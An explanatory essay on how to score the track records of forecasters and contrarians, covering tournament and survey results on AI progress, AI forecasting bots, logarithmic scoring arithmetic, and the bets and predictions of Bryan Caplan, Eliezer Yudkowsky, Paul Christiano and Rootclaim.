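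By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and the fourth was on the annual mathematics contest for school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
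| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off every time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters had also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by the widest margin in a contest that the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

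Rapid progress in language models underlies all four results in the table, so they are not separate failures. But they are what one would expect from people who have learned to start from base rates. That habit helps on most questions about world politics, where things usually stay as they are, and fails when a technology is improving unusually fast.

On climate technology, both superforecasters and specialists expected faster change than occurred, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

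Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The AI enthusiasts looked like the best forecasters only on questions about AI, where their enthusiasm was right. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, so being far from the median was generally no advantage. It was an advantage on AI, but only for people who predicted faster progress than the median forecast.

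Individual participants did worse than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of long-term risks, so the results cannot show who is right about extinction. A specialist who fears AI and a superforecaster who doesn't could both have scored well.

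### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Later surveys have tested a wider range of opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted, in a survey by the website AI Digest, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, a view well outside the mainstream.

The forecasters' median predictions were good. They predicted that the best AI would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. On a test of machine learning tasks, where human experts score 1, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their predictions were too high on a programming test (88% predicted, 80.9% actual) and too low on tests of computer use (60%, 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62%, 82%). Their largest error was on the combined revenue of OpenAI,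 Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion a year and which reached $30.4 billion.

Within the survey, however, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A bold long-term view apparently did not help respondents predict the next twelve months. Such views may have helped respondents as a group do better than the public, but people who follow AI closely enough to take such a survey also know more about it.

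The Forecasting Research Institute has asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for regular forecasts since 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer who took part, later compared the forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less.

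The people who expected the fastest AI progress forecast it best. Todd thought that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months usually arrived in six to eighteen. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers dismissed as far-fetched when it appeared. Company heads have a financial interest in sounding optimistic, but they also see their laboratories' unreleased work. This makes them more like a stock analyst who visits the shops than an economist who reads the same statistics as everyone else.

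They were not right about everything. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and his own forecast of AI companies' revenue for 2026 may prove too high. He also scored his own predictions, and some of the early ones were not formal forecasts.

Expert consensus can be far off, as an example from mathematics shows. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and producing new ideas.

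The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts predicted a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by 2030. That was far above their group's median. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, so their forecasts were much closer than their colleagues'. They would look like contrarians within a group chosen for good judgement. It is still unknown whether the same people are more accurate on other subjects.

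Superforecasters have been changing their minds about AI faster than experts have. In a survey that ended in May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale, had risen by 0.39 in nine months, while experts' had risen by 0.20. The superforecasters' median forecast is now that by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median, AI will complete programming tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability.

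They may still be too slow. Both groups predicted that the longest such task by the end of 2026 would take about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, a new model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI programs now enter forecasting tournaments. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the ten best programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. The programs scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

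In the spring, the humans had the better forecast on 64% of the questions but won only narrowly overall, because the programs won by more when they won. In the summer, four of the ten humans still beat every individual program.

Some lessons from these contests apply to human crowds. A team of the ten best programs did far better than a team of all 274, which scored −12.08. Most of the builders in a 2025 survey used one of a few leading models, so adding more programs often adds more of the same mistakes. The builder of the best program with published code included the model Grok partly because its errors differ from the others'. Adding a model with different errors helps only if it is also accurate enough.

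AI forecasting also improved faster than expected. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses up to May, quoted a projection that AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test, around November 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, had written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best humans.

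By November, Scott Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions. Its ability is less certain on other kinds, including conditional questions such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many contrarian claims in economics are conditional, including Sumner's view that the 2008 recession would have been much milder if the Federal Reserve had followed a looser policy. No tournament can score that claim, because the Fed did not follow that policy.

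## The scored records and wagers of individual contrarians

Most famous contrarians never enter a forecasting tournament, so anyone who wants to score them has to build a record from their published work. The scorer lists every checkable prediction the person has made, including the dull ones, with the probability the person gave it and the probability informed people gave it at the time. Once the outcomes are known, the scorer can compare the accuracy of the two sets of probabilities.

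### How many predictions it takes

The logarithmic score suits this job. A forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who gave 30% to an event that occurs scores ln 0.3, or −1.20, and someone who gave it 10% scores −2.30. The gap of 1.10 is the logarithm of 3, because the first forecaster thought the event three times as likely. Adding the gaps over many predictions is equivalent to multiplying these ratios, which gives the odds that one set of probabilities is better than the other.

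Suppose a contrarian gives 30% to each of a series of unrelated events, and the consensus gives 10%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in the contrarian's favour by 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. If the contrarian is right and 30% of the events happen, the average gain per prediction is:

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, which is 3.00, so the contrarian needs about 20 predictions. If the consensus is right and only 10% of the events happen, the consensus gains on average:

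0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) = −0.110 + 0.226 = 0.116

It then takes about 26 predictions to reach 20 to 1 against the contrarian. The same calculation gives very different numbers for other disagreements:

| Contrarian says | Consensus says | Predictions needed if the contrarian is right | Predictions needed if the consensus is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 10% | 20 | 26 |
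| 60% | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 3% | 1% | 230 | 325 |

Suppose one contrarian says 3% when the consensus is 1%, and another says 30% when the consensus is 10%. Both give three times the consensus probability, but the first needs more than ten times as many predictions to show that they are right. Nearly all the evidence in favor of either contrarian comes from events that happen. If their probabilities are correct, 20 predictions at 30% will include about six such events, while it takes about 230 predictions at 3% to include seven.

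These are averages, and luck matters a lot in short records. After 20 predictions, a contrarian whose 30% estimates are accurate has only a 58% chance of having reached odds of 20 to 1 in their favor, and an 11% chance of being behind the consensus. The figures also hold only if the predictions are independent.

A sceptic may reasonably remain unconvinced even by evidence that favours the contrarian by 20 to 1. Someone who began by giving the contrarian a 5% chance of having the better probability estimates would raise it to about 51%.

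### Bryan Caplan's bets

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, rejects many widely held views. He has argued, for example, that education does little for people's abilities and that mental illness mostly reflects unusual preferences. He also keeps a public list of his bets. By January 2020 he had won 20 out of 20. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, later counted 23 out of 23. Caplan still hadn't lost a bet when Metaculus opened *The Bryan Caplan Collection* in March 2024.

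Caplan thinks his betting record reflects skill. On Econlib in 2020, he compared a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins, and a betting record to a tennis ranking. He also follows the Bettors' Oath, his promise to bet on any public statement he makes or withdraw it. Yudkowsky agreed with him in a 2017 Econlib comment, telling sceptical readers to "beware of being too smart to see the bloody obvious".

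If every bet had been a coin toss, the chance of winning all 23 would be about 1 in 8 million. Lucky streaks turn up when enough people try. But as another Econlib post noted, tens of millions of Americans buy shares and very few are public intellectuals, so luck is a much better explanation for a stock picker's perfect record than for Caplan's.

Caplan was very likely to win some of his bets. His inventory of them (Caplan 2016) includes one from 2007 in which he staked $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a congressman from Texas, would not be the next president. To expect a profit at those odds, he had to be at least 99.5% sure, as almost everyone was. Most of his other bets were at even odds, but Gelman's readers thought many of them were just as lopsided. One opponent took even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination while 14 candidates were still running and Donald Trump was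 the front runner. Another took even odds that the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson, who ended up with a little over 3% of the vote, would get 5%.

Gelman attributes Caplan's record to good judgement about which bets to take. People come to him with strong, unrealistic opinions, and he turns them into bets. Someone who can wait for easy bets will have a very high win rate, and nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down, because he has never said. The tennis comparison fails because a player can't climb the rankings by choosing only opponents who have never played.

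If Caplan was 97% sure of winning each of his 23 bets, the value of his streak under the logarithmic score depends on whose probabilities his are compared with.

| Chance of each win according to a rival forecaster | Odds that Caplan's probabilities were better, after 23 wins |
|---|---|
| 50% (the opponent who accepts even odds) | 4 million to 1 |
| 90% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 95% | 1.6 to 1 |

Caplan knows more than the people who bet against him. But his 23 straight wins are almost no evidence that he knows more than a well-informed observer who would have given him a 95% chance of winning each bet.

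Placing his record properly on this scale would require the prediction-market odds or the average expert forecast at the time of each bet.

Caplan was also defending the ordinary view in most of these bets. His opponents expected France, Germany or Italy to leave the euro, or a fringe candidate to do well. His streak is therefore mainly evidence that things usually stay much as they are, and is little evidence about whether he is right about education.

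He has fared worse when he bet against informed opinion. Some years ago he took the sceptical side of a bet on global temperatures because he thought climatologists were too sure of their models and the upward trend might be noise. The bet settles in the late 2020s, and by January 2020 readers were already noting that he expected to lose.

Caplan's other likely loss is a bet on AI. In early 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics exam, he argued that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, that no AI would get A's on five of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan described his "surprise and no small dismay".

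Two losses would still leave him with a fine record of 23 wins in 25. But if he had been 97% sure of winning those two as well, the odds between him and the rival who always said 90% would go from 5.6 to 1 in his favor to about 2 to 1 against him.

The economist Julian Simon won a wager with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had expected raw materials to become more expensive. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets in 1995, and he refused them all because he thought they weren't really about human well-being. His refusal may have been reasonable, but his record of one win and no losses leaves out those bets.

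### Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions

Yudkowsky has made larger and stranger claims than Caplan, and he did more than almost anyone to persuade people that advanced AI might kill everyone. By 2022 he was writing as though this were nearly certain. In reply, Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, put together six examples of what he considered dramatic and overconfident judgements:

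- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to have a key insight, after which their AI would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
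- He treated the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, though Garfinkel thought they had large gaps.
- He relied on a mathematical argument about how rational agents must behave, which later critics found much weaker than he had supposed.
- He had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked the list and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the list. Only the first two examples are predictions that had clearly failed, and the last is a complaint about how Yudkowsky responded to failure.

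A list of misses cannot yield a score, because someone who made 200 predictions and got 90% of them right would still have 20 misses. The size of each miss is also unclear. Yudkowsky called his prediction that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 a guess and gave no probability. Suppose informed people in 1999 gave it a 2% chance. If Yudkowsky gave it 60%, its failure to arrive is evidence of about 2.5 to 1 against him. If he gave it 90%, the evidence is nearly 10 to 1.

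Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had long ago disowned what he wrote before about 2002. Changing his mind is some evidence that he learned from the mistakes, but the predictions still belong in the record. Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology example especially relevant because Yudkowsky was making much the same claim then as now, that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone and that most informed people did not see it.

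The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that other people look better mainly because they never made big claims. Ngo wanted readers to use Yudkowsky's views to decide which ideas to take seriously, much as Scott Alexander recommended judging thinkers by their best ideas. He also noted that someone who publishes their independent judgement will look more erratic than someone who has already adjusted theirs toward everyone else's, even if the first person's thinking is more useful to the group.

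Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker doesn't make someone unusually good at estimating probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, added that the probabilities matter to anyone who has to act now, such as a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics. If AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone this century, preventing another catastrophe later in the century is worth only a twentieth as much as it would otherwise be.

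Ngo proposed correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still giving his views some weight. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research programme and other researchers give them 10%. Ngo would cut the 90% to 45% and give it a weight of 30%, which yields 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%, about twice the other researchers' figure. This is sensible, but both the discount and the weight are guesses. Researchers could estimate them from a scored record, but not from Garfinkel's list.

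### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

One of Yudkowsky's disagreements did have probabilities attached in advance. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to develop more gradually, argued about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written early the next year, Christiano put his own probability at 8% and took Yudkowsky's to be 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem, and Yudkowsky offered no number for that.

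Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so if there was one, he would gain a factor of 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If there was no medal, Christiano would gain a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance on the International Math Olympiad. The company said its model worked under the same conditions as students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet access or other tools (Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Two days later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced that Google's Gemini had reached the same standard. Both systems scored 35 out of 42 and solved every problem except the sixth, which is meant to be the hardest (Willison 2025). Christiano accepted that he had lost on the gold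 medal, but he had also doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system did.

Yudkowsky's 16% also compares well with the forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters gave 2.3% and specialists gave 8.6%. He assigned the actual outcome about 7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and nearly twice the probability that the specialists did. Both groups answered several months after he did, which should have helped them.

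The bet is only one result, and Yudkowsky too had thought a gold medal unlikely. If each win doubled the odds in his favor, he would need five in a row to reach 20 to 1. A reader thought even a factor of 2 was far too generous, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested something closer to 1.05. Christiano conceded that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky was the contrarian. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would have sided with him.

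Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for predictions that would test their deeper disagreement and found almost none that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky listed some developments that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model and a doubling of the world economy within four years. He expected the world to end before anyone could check them.

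### Rootclaim's $100,000 debate

Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, uses probability calculations to answer disputed questions. It concluded that the virus that causes COVID-19 had probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while most virologists who had studied the question thought it had passed to people from animals. Rootclaim offered to wager $100,000 on a debate about its conclusion, and Peter Miller, who like Wilf was not a virologist, accepted.

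Each side staked $100,000, and both agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer. The debaters argued in three long video sessions and submitted written material. In February 2024 both judges decided in favour of an animal origin, and Miller won the money.

Rootclaim kept its position, arguing that the judges had made mistakes in reasoning about probabilities and that a live debate rewards whoever can recall more details and answer faster. One reader of *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* also called the debate a very poor way to evaluate such a question, and noted that both sides had a financial interest in the outcome, with $100,000 at stake. The essay's writer would once have bet 2 to 1 on a laboratory leak, but after reading the arguments that followed the debate, he found it far less plausible than an animal origin. He was persuaded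 most by how the early cases clustered around a market in Wuhan.

Like the bet Lewis described on whether an expert will find an argument persuasive, the debate is a useful test. Two careful people heard Rootclaim's best case from its strongest advocates and weren't convinced, which should lower an outsider's confidence in it. But their verdict is an opinion about the evidence, so it can't be scored as an outcome. The question remains open. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, expert advisers to the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals but that they could not rule anything out, partly because China had not shared data they needed.

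Even a definite answer would add only one entry to a record that needs several. Suppose Rootclaim gave a laboratory leak 90% and the consensus gave it 20%. Proof of an animal origin would then favour the consensus probabilities over Rootclaim's by 8 to 1, while proof of a leak would favour Rootclaim's by 4.5 to 1.

### Claims that are hard to score

Many contrarian claims are never precise enough to be scored. The 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson fills a 741-page book, and people still disagree about who has done better. Garfinkel thought Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data had held up well, but also mentioned that Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end.

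Turning an opinion into a bet forces people to be precise, and it often makes them less sure of themselves. One of Gelman's readers regularly asks people who call something certain to bet $100 against his $10, and finds that their odds move much closer to even. But a precise bet can fail to test the actual disagreement. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. His opponent thought the union was about to fall apart. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by about a month. Readers of Bet On It disagreed about whether this was luck. One argued that it would have been unfair for Caplan to lose, since the union hadn't collapsed. Another replied that one member's departure had always been a bad test of collapse.

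Other claims are precise but take too long to settle. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes his bet with Yudkowsky on human extinction. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky must return the money plus an additional amount if people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be left to record the result.

A later bet between Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who has written extensively about the dangers of AI, runs to the end of 2044. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year before the bet ends, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Ignoring interest, the bet makes sense for Karnofsky if he puts the chance of such a change above one in six, and for Caplan if he puts it below. The bet may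 not be settled until the end of 2044, long after people need to decide which of them to listen to about AI.

Long waits also make it harder to find a consensus probability for comparison, because traders with better uses for their money won't correct a wrong price. One reader pushed the price in the prediction market on the Olympiad bet down from 58% to 40%. The reader thought the trade was a bargain but complained that it would tie up the money for years.

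### Skill in one field and records nobody kept

A long record in one field may not predict success in another. Caplan's wins cover elections, unemployment and European politics, but many of them could come from one good habit, doubting predictions of dramatic change. Twenty-three wins from the same habit are weaker evidence than 23 unrelated successes, especially about cases where the habit fails. It failed him on GPT-4, as it failed the superforecasters who underestimated progress in AI.

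Yudkowsky's record has the same difficulty in reverse. His readiness to expect dramatic change served him badly on nanotechnology and rather well on the Olympiad. Scoring his AI predictions separately would help, but there would be very few of them. A contrarian with 24 scored predictions spread evenly over six fields has only four in each, and it takes about 20 to judge one who says 30% where others say 10%.

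Finally, people choose whether to keep a record. If everyone who loses early gives up and never mentions it, readers will see only perfect records, like the people who heard only the swindler's eight correct stock tips. Caplan's list is more reliable because he publishes bets before they are settled, including a temperature bet he expected to lose. Gelman's readers noted that other people may have equally good records and not advertise them.

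Critics can distort a record as easily as its owner can. Caplan's record contains only wins because he chose which bets to accept, and Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's predictions contains only misses because he chose which ones to include. Both men were open about this. A fair comparison would need someone with no stake in the answer to write down the next 20 or 30 disagreements, with each side's probability, before the outcomes are known.
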